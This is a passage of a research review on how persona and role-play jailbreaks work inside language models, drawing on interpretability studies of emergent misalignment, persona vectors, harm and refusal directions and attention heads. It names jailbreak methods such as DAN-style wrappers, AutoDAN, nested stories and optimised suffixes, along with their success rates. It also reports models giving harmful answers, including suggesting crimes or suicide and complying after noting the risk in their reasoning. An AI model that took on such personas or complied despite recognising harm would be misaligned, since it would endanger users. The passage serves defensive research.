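The character reading has the most direct evidence, much of it from work on a different problem. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect in versions of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. For example, the car-advice version suggested robbing a bank first when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

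The researchers compared the model's activations before and after this training. They ran both versions on 44 questions likely to reveal misalignment and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features had become more active. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features of most interest in turn, and picked the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

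The strongest of these features, called "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary documents on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned versions away from it suppressed their misalignment.

Wang and colleagues report that the feature is strongly active on jailbreak prompts, particularly those that ask the model to adopt a persona. This connects the jailbreaks with a feature that can cause harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show that the feature makes the jailbreaks work. A feature for quotations from unpleasant people should be active on a prompt that describes an unpleasant person, even if the model then refuses. The steering experiments used the 44 evaluation questions, so they don't show whether suppressing the feature during a jailbreak would restore the refusal.

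The feature is also active when the model reads ordinary text such as a gangster's dialogue in a novel, which suggests that it represents a kind of character rather than the model itself. Steering seems to take a representation the model uses for other people's speech and make the model speak that way itself.

Some of the evidence does look like a changed self-description. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, to make versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, give bad answers. In its reasoning, the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. The retrained versions mentioned other personas more often, including the DAN character from the well-known jailbreak. But these changes followed retraining, not a jailbreak prompt, and a model can write that it is playing DAN while still representing itself as a model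 playing a character.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Training on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to any of these and concerned things such as prompt structure.

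One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B is active on attempts to push the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering an otherwise well-behaved version of the model with this feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from training on bad advice. The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, although it sometimes added that these were hypothetical. That disclaimer could mean that the model was still treating what it said as a performance, or that the steering was only partly effective.

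The researchers searched a million web documents for those that activated this feature most, and found a good deal of fiction about villains. They don't know whether the model was trained on those pages, but the result agrees with the OpenAI team's finding that features of this kind are active on characters in stories. A representation reserved for the model itself would be unlikely to activate on fictional characters.

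Steering in the opposite direction gives mixed evidence that the model's picture of itself is what changes. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%, which supports that explanation. But in Gemma 2 9B, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered the rate from 27.5% to 1.3%. That worked about as well, even though the feature isn't about the model's identity. Identity may be one of several parts of a well-behaved manner, and strengthening any one of them may strengthen the others.

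### Persona vectors and persona-aligned jailbreaks

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits such as evil or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Unlike the Assistant Axis, a persona vector measures movement towards a particular trait, so it might help to tell the angel from the demon.

The projection can establish different things depending on which tokens researchers use. At the assistant-start tokens, before the answer begins, they could treat a high score for evil as a prediction and check it against the answer. A score averaged over the answer partly reflects the words the model has already produced, as do the role vectors behind the Assistant Axis.

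In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied persona vectors to jailbreaks. They measured projections from the model's answers, so their results don't establish whether its state at the end of a prompt predicts the trait. In a model trained to have an evil character, answers with larger projections onto the evil vector were also rated more evil.

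For these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers written in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating (confidently making things up) character. They then tested "persona-aligned jailbreaks", which are prompts framed to suit the trained character, on 100 malicious instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave usable harmful help.

| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
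|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The prompts that worked on most of the evil models almost never worked on the originals. This supports the idea that a prompt can bring out a character that training has put in place. It gives little reason to think that ordinary persona jailbreaks work this way, since the prompts had almost no effect without that training. Su and colleagues' prompts also differ from the ship's cook prompt in avoiding the usual role-play keywords.

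Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals whatever it teaches, which could explain some of the rise. Another experiment partly answers this objection by training models to show the bad character only when a trigger word appeared. These models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests without the trigger, but attacks that combined the trigger with a persona-aligned prompt succeeded between 44% and 95% of the time. A general loss of refusals would have affected the untriggered requests too, so the change in these models was more selective.

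The activations followed the same pattern. Successful persona-aligned jailbreaks had high projections onto the evil vector, while failed direct requests stayed near the baseline. But the jailbreak answers contained harmful instructions and the others were refusals, so many other directions might also have separated the two groups. A fairer comparison would be between successful and failed runs of the same wrapper. Su and colleagues call their persona-vector evidence correlational.

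### The model's view of the user

A wrapper also changes what the model can infer about the user. The ship's cook prompt, for example, suggests that the user is a writer or someone who enjoys pretending. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, whose steering results showed that the model's view of the user affects refusal, tested four favourable views (curious, altruistic, power-avoidant and law-abiding) and their opposites on Llama 2 13B chat. They used a preference for coffee over tea as a control.

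They conveyed each view in two ways. First, they placed about 100 first-person statements before the request, in which the user said, for example, that they valued intellectual integrity. Second, they turned the statements into yes-or-no questions, computed a steering vector from the difference between the two answers, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations.

Of the personas described in writing, only the curious one significantly raised the model's response rate, and most of the unfavourable ones lowered it. The researchers suspect that the model gives less weight to claims of virtue than to admissions of vice. About a tenth of the requests in the test set had become harmless when another model reworded them, and the written claims made the model refuse harmless requests as well. Steering mainly affected answers to the requests that were still harmful.

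Next, they tried to find out how steering changed the model's interpretation of a request. They used Patchscopes, a form of activation patching that inserts activations from one run into a second prompt, which the model then continues. Here the second prompt asked for the motivation behind a request, and activations from the steered run replaced the request itself. The continuation is a rough description of what those activations contain.

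After the researchers subtracted the vector for a selfish user, the model's descriptions became very charitable. It described a request for misinformation about a current event as a wish to write a fictional study that would encourage critical thinking, and a request about making a loud noise with household items as a fun project to help someone relax. Adding the vector instead made the model more likely to attribute bad motives to the user.

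Free-form descriptions are easy to read selectively, so the researchers also measured the effect with two words. They had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared its probabilities for "good" and "bad":

(*p*(good) − *p*(bad)) / (*p*(good) + *p*(bad))

They then subtracted the value for the unsteered model. Suppose steering gives "good" a probability of 3% and "bad" 1%. The score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the two words were equally likely without steering, the baseline is 0, so steering raised the score by 0.5. The measured scores agreed with the descriptions. Good motives were more likely when the researchers subtracted the selfish vector than when they added it.

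This is the most direct evidence for any of the readings that the *meaning* of a request can change inside a model, with a matching change in refusal. However, a steering vector caused the change, not a jailbreak. The experiment that used ordinary text suggests that telling the model good things about the user is a poor way to get the same result. A fictional scenario might work better because it supplies an innocent purpose without asking the model to trust anyone, but this is a guess until someone applies the same readout to a role-play wrapper.

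The steering vectors were also less specific than their names suggest. At layer 13, the vector for a selfish user had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the vector for refusal, so subtracting one is similar to subtracting the other. Some of that overlap may come from the format, since vectors built from "yes" answers resembled one another regardless of the question. Adding the "altruistic" vector and subtracting the "selfish" one had different effects, although they should have been nearly the same intervention. The experiment only partly separates the user interpretation from the compliance interpretation.

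### Willingness to comply

On the compliance reading, the wrapper works because it lowers the model's resistance to instructions, and the character the model plays and its changed view of the user are both incidental. If the persona part of a wrapper added little to the effect of the surrounding instructions, that would support this reading.

Greater obedience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Instructing Llama 2 13B chat to comply had almost no effect, and when Lu and colleagues steered jailbroken models back towards the Assistant, the models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing. If the jailbreaks had only made the models more obedient, steering them back should have made them refuse.

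The OpenAI experiments separate obedience from bad character more cleanly. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request and never refuse for safety reasons. Although it was about as compliant as a model can be, it gave misaligned answers on only 7% of their evaluation. Those answers were confined to a few narrow areas, though one was serious (it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user). It did not show the broad misalignment of the models trained on bad advice. Greater obedience also would not explain why the car-advice model suggested a bank robbery when nobody had asked it for crimes.

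The results of Su and colleagues support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The sycophantic models were the hardest of the three kinds to jailbreak. If compliance were what mattered, they should have been the easiest, because they were trained to be servile and agreeable. But each kind received prompts written to suit its own character, so the prompts for the sycophantic models may just have been weaker.

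These findings show that a model's compliance and its character can change separately, but they don't show that this happens in every jailbreak. The ship's cook prompt could well change both, since it gives the model a character and orders it to stay in that character. It is reasonable to conclude from present evidence that persona jailbreaks activate representations of other characters, and that these representations can influence what a model does. The stronger claim, that the model comes to represent *itself* as someone else, would need evidence that the representation of the Assistant is displaced while the character speaks. None of these studies measured that during a jailbreak of an ordinary model.

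### Translating activations into sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, describe a model's internal state in plain English, which might seem to settle the question. As The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains, one network turns an activation into a written description, and a second network turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards both networks when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which encourages descriptions that contain the information the second network needs.

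Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that the engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it declined to blackmail him. The model never mentioned in its visible reasoning that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations did. It would be very informative to apply the method to the ship's cook prompt. A researcher could compare the descriptions at the assistant-start tokens with and without the wrapper, and check whether they mention a cook, a novel, a trustworthy user or an order to obey.

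No published work seems to have applied natural language autoencoders to jailbreak prompts. The Decoder describes uses involving test awareness, faulty training data, misreported tool results and hidden flaws in a model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents tests for knowledge that a model does not reveal, for models misled by a hint and for fabrications that models don't admit. Applying the autoencoders to jailbreak prompts is feasible, since Anthropic has released trained versions for open models including Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models that Lu and colleagues used for the Assistant Axis.

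The descriptions would need careful handling, because one that reads well can still be wrong. They were right about general topics roughly 64% of the time, but about specific details such as quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing also found that training the autoencoders for longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a weakness that matters especially for the four readings. In 320 comparisons drawn from 40 conversations, the true account of an activation always ranked above accounts of other activations. But it ranked above fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four wrong claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. "The model is a ship's cook" and "the model is writing a ship's cook" differ in a single claim, so the descriptions would probably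 show that there was a cook in the story but could easily be wrong about whether the model took itself to be him.

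## Does a jailbroken model still register that the request is harmful?

A prompt that casts the model as a ship's cook might get it to answer a dangerous question in one of two ways, whatever character the model represents itself as. On the concealment account, the wrapper hides the harm by making the request resemble part of a story about a galley and its crew, and the model processes it much as it would a question about fish stew. On the override account, the model registers the harm as usual, but something in the wrapper prevents a refusal.

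If a jailbreak hides the harm from the model, developers need to make models better at recognising disguised dangerous requests. If the model registers the harm and answers anyway, a detector could pick up that recognition while the model is complying.

Testing the accounts requires a measure of harm that is separate from refusal. The refusal direction is unsuitable because it may mix the two.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

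Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last assistant-start token. Only a few template tokens separate the two. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The researchers had noticed that deleting the template tokens made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. They suspected that the models form much of their refusal only after reaching those tokens.

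To find out what each position encodes, they used requests on which the models made mistakes. They first averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model refused, and for harmless requests that it answered. They then took harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, often because of a violent-sounding word, and checked which average each was closer to:

*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, *μ*(harmful, refused)) − cos(*h*, *μ*(harmless, answered))

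Here *h* is the activation, each *μ* is one of the averages, and cos is the cosine similarity. If an activation has a similarity of 0.8 to the first average and 0.6 to the second, it scores 0.2 and counts as closer to the harmful requests.

At the last token of the request, the model's internal representations grouped requests by whether they were harmful, and this mostly held even for harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the last assistant-start token, they instead grouped requests by whether the model refused them.

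Zhao and colleagues subtracted averages at each position to obtain a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one to harmless requests could make Llama 3 refuse, in up to 94% of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Because both directions could cause refusals, the researchers needed a test in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers.

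In one experiment, the model was given a description of a request and had to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so it had to use an agreeable word to judge a request harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

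The results for the harmfulness direction are more convincing than those for the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction makes words like "No" more likely anyway, so an unchanged "No" doesn't show that the model's judgement of the request stayed the same. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm but added the refusal direction to every token. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when added only to the request.

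### What happens to the harm score during a jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues then scored successful jailbreaks of three types: optimised suffixes, persuasion (rewording the request with a respectable-sounding reason for it) and templates. The templates are wrappers like the ship's cook prompt. One gives the model a foul-mouthed comic persona and ends with the harmful request.

Refusal scores generally fell below zero, as one would expect for prompts that the models answered. The harm score, measured at the end of the prompt's text and averaged over all layers, often stayed positive. The researchers turned it into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags any prompt with a positive harm score. Its accuracy on successful jailbreaks is therefore also the share in which the harm score remained on the harmful side:

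| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

These figures support the override account for suffixes and, in the two Llama models, for templates. Persuasion seems to conceal the harm in a substantial share of cases, and nearly half of the templates seem to do the same in Qwen2. The same kind of attack may therefore work differently in different models.

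The researchers tested harmless requests, but they did not run a control with harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates. A template about a character with no rules might raise the harm score by itself, in which case a score of 100% would partly reflect the template rather than the request.

A low harm score can also be misleading, because the models represent different kinds of harm somewhat differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the matching refusal directions. The Qwen2 version of Latent Guard detected only about 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category, in a moderation dataset containing kinds of harm that its reference examples covered poorly. Adding a few relevant examples raised this to between 83% and 95%, so the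 model evidently had information about those harms that the original score didn't capture.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it began to accept new harmful requests. Its harm scores for those new requests barely changed. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than a jailbreak prompt, but it is a fairly clear case of a model answering requests it still registers as harmful.

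### Evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive case for concealment. It applied seven jailbreak methods to three Llama models and two Vicuna models, which are fine-tuned versions of Llama. An earlier preprint, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), appears to be a first version of the same study, since it has the same lead author, the same numbers of models and methods, and a nearly identical abstract. Its agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

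The researchers trained probes to separate 200 harmful requests from harmless counterparts. For example, the counterpart to a question about stealing personal information was one about protecting it. The probes used the activation at the last token of each prompt. In Llama 2 7B, their accuracy on held-out requests was about 99% from roughly the tenth layer onwards.

They then ran the probes on jailbreak prompts. The probes classified most of them as safe in the early layers, where the probes are also less reliable. In the later layers of Llama 2 7B, the results varied by jailbreak method. Prompts that nested the request in stories within stories, placed it in a document to be completed, or encrypted it and asked for code to process it still looked safe. Prompts from AutoDAN, a method that evolves wrappers resembling the DAN prompt, looked harmful by the final layers. Prompts from GPTFuzz,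 whose example prompt casts the model as an imaginary digital assistant, fell near the boundary between safe and harmful. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz prompts resemble the ship's cook example more than an encrypted request does, and neither method hid the harm especially well by this measure.

It is doubtful, however, that the probes measured harm. He and colleagues interpreted the directions they had found by looking up the vocabulary words most strongly associated with each. For two of the three kinds of probe, these included "Sure" and "certain" at the safe end, and "cannot" and, in one case, "Sorry" at the harmful end. They took this as confirmation that the directions encode safety. But models also use these words to begin complying or refusing, and the probes read the position just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless ones at that position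 simply because the model is about to answer both.

The same objection applies to earlier reports of such a shift, including *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball et al., 2024), which interprets the shift as reduced perception of harm.

He and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that push it towards refusing or complying. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 strongly favoured words of refusal on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 favoured words of compliance on harmless ones. On a scale where 1 is a head's usual activity on the requests it responds to, nested stories lowered the refusal head's activity to 0.10 and raised the compliance head's to 1.00.

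The paper concludes that all seven methods suppress refusal and strengthen compliance, but its measurements don't fully support this. With optimised suffixes, the refusal head in Llama 2 7B stayed at 1.00 while the compliance head rose to 0.98. With AutoDAN prompts, the refusal head fell only to 0.76 and the compliance head barely changed. So in some successful jailbreaks, the model gave harmful help even though a strong refusal signal was present at the end of the prompt.

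In one AutoDAN example, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the requested material. The refusal head was active during the opening words and faded afterwards. A measurement taken before the first word of the answer would have indicated a refusal, which was accurate only for the first sentence or two.

The researchers found that prompts the probe scored as safer also produced larger changes in these heads, with a correlation between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the model. This is weaker support than it seems because the two measures overlap by construction. The researchers identified the heads by their effect on two words, which they chose using the probe's direction.

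In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers traced a clearer case of concealment, a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The dangerous word did not appear in the prompt, so the model had to assemble it from pieces of innocuous text. It wrote the word one piece at a time, without first forming an internal representation of the complete word. The dangerous topic appeared in plain text only after the model had written the word, and even then the model began to comply before refusing. The researchers attribute part of the delay to the model's tendency to finish a sentence grammatically once it has started.

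In this case there was little harm for the model to register while it read the prompt. But the ship's cook prompt contains an openly worded request, so it could conceal the harm only if the model processed those words and still represented their meaning as harmless.

### Attention heads that jailbreaks suppress or leave active

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that jailbreaks disable only part of a model's response to harm. For both Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, they took the refusal direction at a middle layer and worked backwards through the weights to calculate how much each earlier attention head contributes to it.

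They compared these contributions across ordinary harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same harmful requests that succeeded. The jailbreak methods included optimised suffixes, AutoDAN and prompts containing many examples of compliance. Only 378 of about 10,000 attack prompts produced a pair that met the criteria for Llama 2, and only 176 did for Llama 3, so the findings describe an unusual minority of attacks.

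Of the 416 attention heads examined in Llama 3, 118 clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. During jailbreaks, 80 of these behaved much as they did on plain harmful requests, 21 contributed less to the refusal direction, and 17 contributed more. The corresponding counts for Llama 2 were 43, 20 and 19. More than 60% of the heads that contributed less were in the first four layers, while those that contributed more were mostly in the middle layers, from 5 to 12.

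To test whether suppressing the early heads could cause compliance, the researchers gave the models harmful requests with no jailbreak. They altered those heads' output so that it pushed against refusal, and did the same to an equal number of random heads for comparison.

| Intervention | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| Eight heads from the suppressed group | 95.0% | 81.6% |
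| The whole suppressed group | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| The same number of random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

These attack success rates are strong evidence that weakening a few early heads is enough to stop refusal. As Yin and colleagues note, they don't show that real jailbreaks work only this way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) supports the general picture with a different measure. In Llama 2, the eight heads that most influence safety had much less combined influence under jailbreak prompts than under the original requests.

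The evidence that the model still registers harm is weaker. When the researchers suppressed the more active middle-layer heads during jailbreaks, the average size of the activity in later heads fell by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so the middle-layer heads help sustain some of the activity that survives the attack. But that activity was already about 44% lower than on plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and about 28% lower in Llama 3. The measure also ignores sign, so a strong push away from refusal counts as much as a strong push towards it.

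Another result from the same paper makes the surviving activity harder to interpret. The researchers divided each head's response between the tokens of the harmful request and those of the surrounding jailbreak text. The request affected the suppressed heads and the more active heads about equally. The surrounding text lowered the response of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the more active heads by about the same amount.

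This explains how one wrapper can weaken some heads while leaving others active, and it means that the increased activity in the middle layers comes mainly from the wrapper. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* states in its plain-language summary that other components continue to recognise the request as harmful. Some of those components may instead be responding to text that resembles a jailbreak. The 80 heads in Llama 3 that behaved much the same with and without the attack are more likely to still be recognising the request as harmful.

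All of these measurements use the refusal direction, which Zhao and colleagues distinguish from harmfulness. The signal that survives a jailbreak could therefore be either recognition of harm or part of a refusal that never reaches the output.

Yin and colleagues do show that some useful information survives in the model's activations. They built a detector from a broader set of components that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. On a set of adversarial prompts called WildJailbreak, reading Qwen 7B's activations gave an F1 score of 0.907, compared with 0.483 for treating the model's own refusals as the warning. A score of 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. However, this supports the override account only if the information is about the request itself and not just the wrapper.

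### Models that write down the risk and comply

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides another kind of evidence. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) examined this reasoning in role-play jailbreaks, the type closest to the ship's cook example.

The researchers took 80 fictional personas from an existing dataset, 20 from each of its four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. They matched each persona with five harmful tasks that suited it, making 400 cases, and rewrote each task as a scene. A language model judged whether the reasoning identified the request as harmful, illegal or against the rules.

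When asked to play villains, the four models whose reasoning was visible identified the risk in 54% (Qwen3 8B), 64% (DeepSeek-V3.2), 66% (Qwen3 32B) and 93% (GPT-OSS-20B) of cases. GPT-OSS-20B is a poor example of a model that identifies the risk but complies anyway, because Qin and colleagues say it mostly refused or dropped the character.

Those three models also justified complying in about 92% of cases, typically by reasoning that they had to stay faithful to the character. The paper states that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the model recognized the harm and then justified complying. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for Qwen3 32B, which gave harmful answers in 86% of the villain cases and identified the risk in 66%. If both figures cover the same cases, the model could have recognized the harm before at most 77% of its harmful answers.

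The same arithmetic still supports the paper's main point. Since 66% and 86% add up to 152%, the model must have both recognized the risk and given a harmful answer in at least 52% of cases. The minimum for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 48%, so both models often wrote down the risk and then complied.

Qin and colleagues also separated the effect of the character's identity from that of the scene. They gave the models the bare task, then the task with a persona, then the full rewritten scene. The bare task obtained harmful help in 58% of cases from Qwen3 32B and 46% from DeepSeek-V3.2. The other attack success rates were as follows:

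| Persona | Qwen3 32B, persona only | Qwen3 32B, full scene | DeepSeek-V3.2, persona only | DeepSeek-V3.2, full scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon | 40% | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| Flawed but good | 40% | 27% | 21% | 27% |
| Egoist | 77% | 84% | 70% | 78% |
| Villain | 90% | 86% | 75% | 84% |

Identity had a large effect. Playing a hero made the models safer than playing no character, and playing a villain made them much less safe. The scene had a smaller and less consistent effect. It lowered the rate of harmful answers by 24 percentage points when Qwen played a hero, but raised it by 9 points when DeepSeek played a villain.

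This difference is hard to explain if fiction alone conceals harm, because the heroes were fictional too. It may still be that only a villain's persona changes how the model represents the request. The researchers also chose different tasks to suit different personas, which could explain part of the difference, though they ran checks for task difficulty.

Written reasoning is indirect evidence of a model's activations. Qin and colleagues call it a proxy and recommend testing their account with probes. A model may write that a request is dangerous because its training rewarded such sentences, even if its representation of harm has little influence on what it does next. It may also register harm in its activations and never mention it. The rate at which Qwen3 8B registered the harm internally could therefore be higher or lower than the 54% figure.

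A judge that saw only the model's reasoning could predict whether the model would go on to comply, with 93.5% agreement. The written justifications are therefore probably related to the outcome, but they could accompany the decision without causing it.

### Where the accounts actually conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because studies measure different things. At the end of the prompt, He and colleagues found that many jailbreaks resemble harmless requests, and Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally resemble requests the model accepts. These findings are compatible with the harm scores that support the override account, which were measured slightly earlier, before the template tokens, because a prompt can look harmful at that position and acceptable a few tokens later.

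The difference in layers also matters less than it seems. He and colleagues found important heads around layers 21 and 26 of Llama 2 7B, while Yin and colleagues, who examined only the layers up to 14 in that model, found the suppressed heads mainly in the first four. He and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the output words, which mostly misses the effect an early head has through later ones. The later refusal head may weaken because early heads are suppressed, although neither paper tested this.

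Whether the model still registers harm depends on the type of attack. Concealment fits the assembled word in Anthropic's example and some persuasive rewordings. Override fits optimised suffixes better, since harm scores almost always stayed positive with them. For persona wrappers, the evidence leans towards override, but Qwen2's harm scores suggest this may not hold for every model.

The ship's cook wrapper could provide a more direct test. A researcher would ask a dangerous question and a harmless one, each with and without the wrapper, and measure the harm score at the last token of the question. If the wrapper hides the harm, the gap between the two questions' scores should be smaller with the wrapper than without it. If the gap stays the same and the model answers both wrapped questions, it would be hard to argue that this prompt hides the harm, even if the wrapper raised both scores.

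## How does an adopted role stop a refusal?

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran a test close to the ship's cook test in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They put harmful and harmless versions of the same request into role-play prompts and measured how much the two versions differed inside the model. The difference was still strong at the words of the request, but most of it had disappeared by the assistant-start tokens, where the model is about to answer.

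The researchers propose that a link between these two points lets the difference between harmful and harmless requests influence whether the model refuses. They call this link the safety relay, and the weakening at the second point safety-relay attenuation. The name describes a pattern in two sets of measurements. They don't claim to have found a mechanism that carries the signal from one point to the other.

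### Matched requests

The harmful requests came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each one, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart by hand with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. For example, a request for how to open the lock on a neighbour's shed unnoticed might be paired with a request for how to open the lock on one's own shed after losing the key. Matching matters because many refusal directions come from comparing AdvBench with everyday instructions on unrelated topics, so they may partly reflect the difference in topic.

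The four wrappers cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, an operator in a security exercise and a historian of security breaches. Each wrapper states the harmful request in plain words. Without a wrapper, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. With a wrapper, their refusal rates, averaged over the four wrappers, were between 0% and 10.4%.

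A wrapper can only reverse a refusal that would otherwise have happened, so the researchers kept only the requests that a model refused without a wrapper. They then compared the requests it still refused inside the wrapper with those it no longer refused. In the second group, some answers were harmful and others were evasive or useless.

### Scoring the gap

For each group, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the request and subtracted the benign average from the harmful one. Without the wrapper, this gives a reference vector *r*. With the wrapper, it gives a second vector *d*. The score measures how much of the reference remains (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

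score = ⟨*d*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²

Here ⟨*d*, *r*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖*r*‖² is the squared length of the reference. Suppose the reference is (4, 0), so its squared length is 16. If the gap inside the wrapper is (3.1, 0.5), the score is (3.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) / 16 = 0.775, so most of the original gap remains. If the gap is (0.4, 0.3), the score is 1.6 / 16 = 0.10.

A low score can mean that the gap has shrunk, turned in another direction, or both. For example, if the gap has a length of 0.5, an eighth of the reference length, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the reference, the score is 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10.

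The researchers repeated the calculation at the assistant-start tokens, using a separate reference for that position. The ranges below cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, with each model's values averaged over the last quarter of its layers.

| Test set | Request, refusal reversed | Assistant start, refusal reversed | Assistant start, refusal retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
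| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

Qwen3 has no figures for retained refusals because it never refused inside any of the wrappers. Its AdvBench scores were 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the assistant-start tokens.

The score at the request was about the same whether or not the jailbreak worked. On AdvBench, it was between 0.74 and 0.83 for the requests that the models still refused. On the same dataset, the gap at the assistant-start tokens had shrunk to between 17% and 29% of its usual length and had also changed direction, with a cosine similarity to the reference of 0.35 to 0.53.

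These results favour the override account for openly worded requests in professional wrappers. They also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens. The same pattern appeared with program-generated role-play prompts, so it doesn't depend entirely on the four handwritten wrappers.

### How much of the pattern is built in?

A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so the activations at a token can't depend on later tokens. Each wrapper's instructions come after the request and therefore can't change the activations measured there. This partly guarantees the high score at the request, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. However, the persona and most of the scenario come before the request and could have reduced the gap.

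The reason Zhao and colleagues gave also helps explain the low score at the assistant-start tokens. When a wrapper succeeds, the model is about to answer both requests. The scores for retained refusals are harder to predict. On AdvBench, the model still refused these requests with less than a third of the usual gap, so a model apparently doesn't need the full signal to refuse.

The wrappers worked so well that the groups of retained refusals were often very small. Llama still refused only four AdvBench requests under the threat-analyst wrapper. The researchers repeated the comparison with a common reference for both groups and left out wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 retained refusals. The score remained higher for retained refusals each time, although Gemma's result depended on a single wrapper when the minimum was 10 or 20.

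Another problem with using a gap is that it can close because the harmful request has come to look harmless or because the harmless one has come to look harmful. Both could have happened here. In later tests with the scenario and instructions but no persona, a language model judge found harmful content in 32% to 43% of the answers to *benign* requests. A wrapper about attacks can evidently lead a model to write about attacks even when the user's question is innocent.

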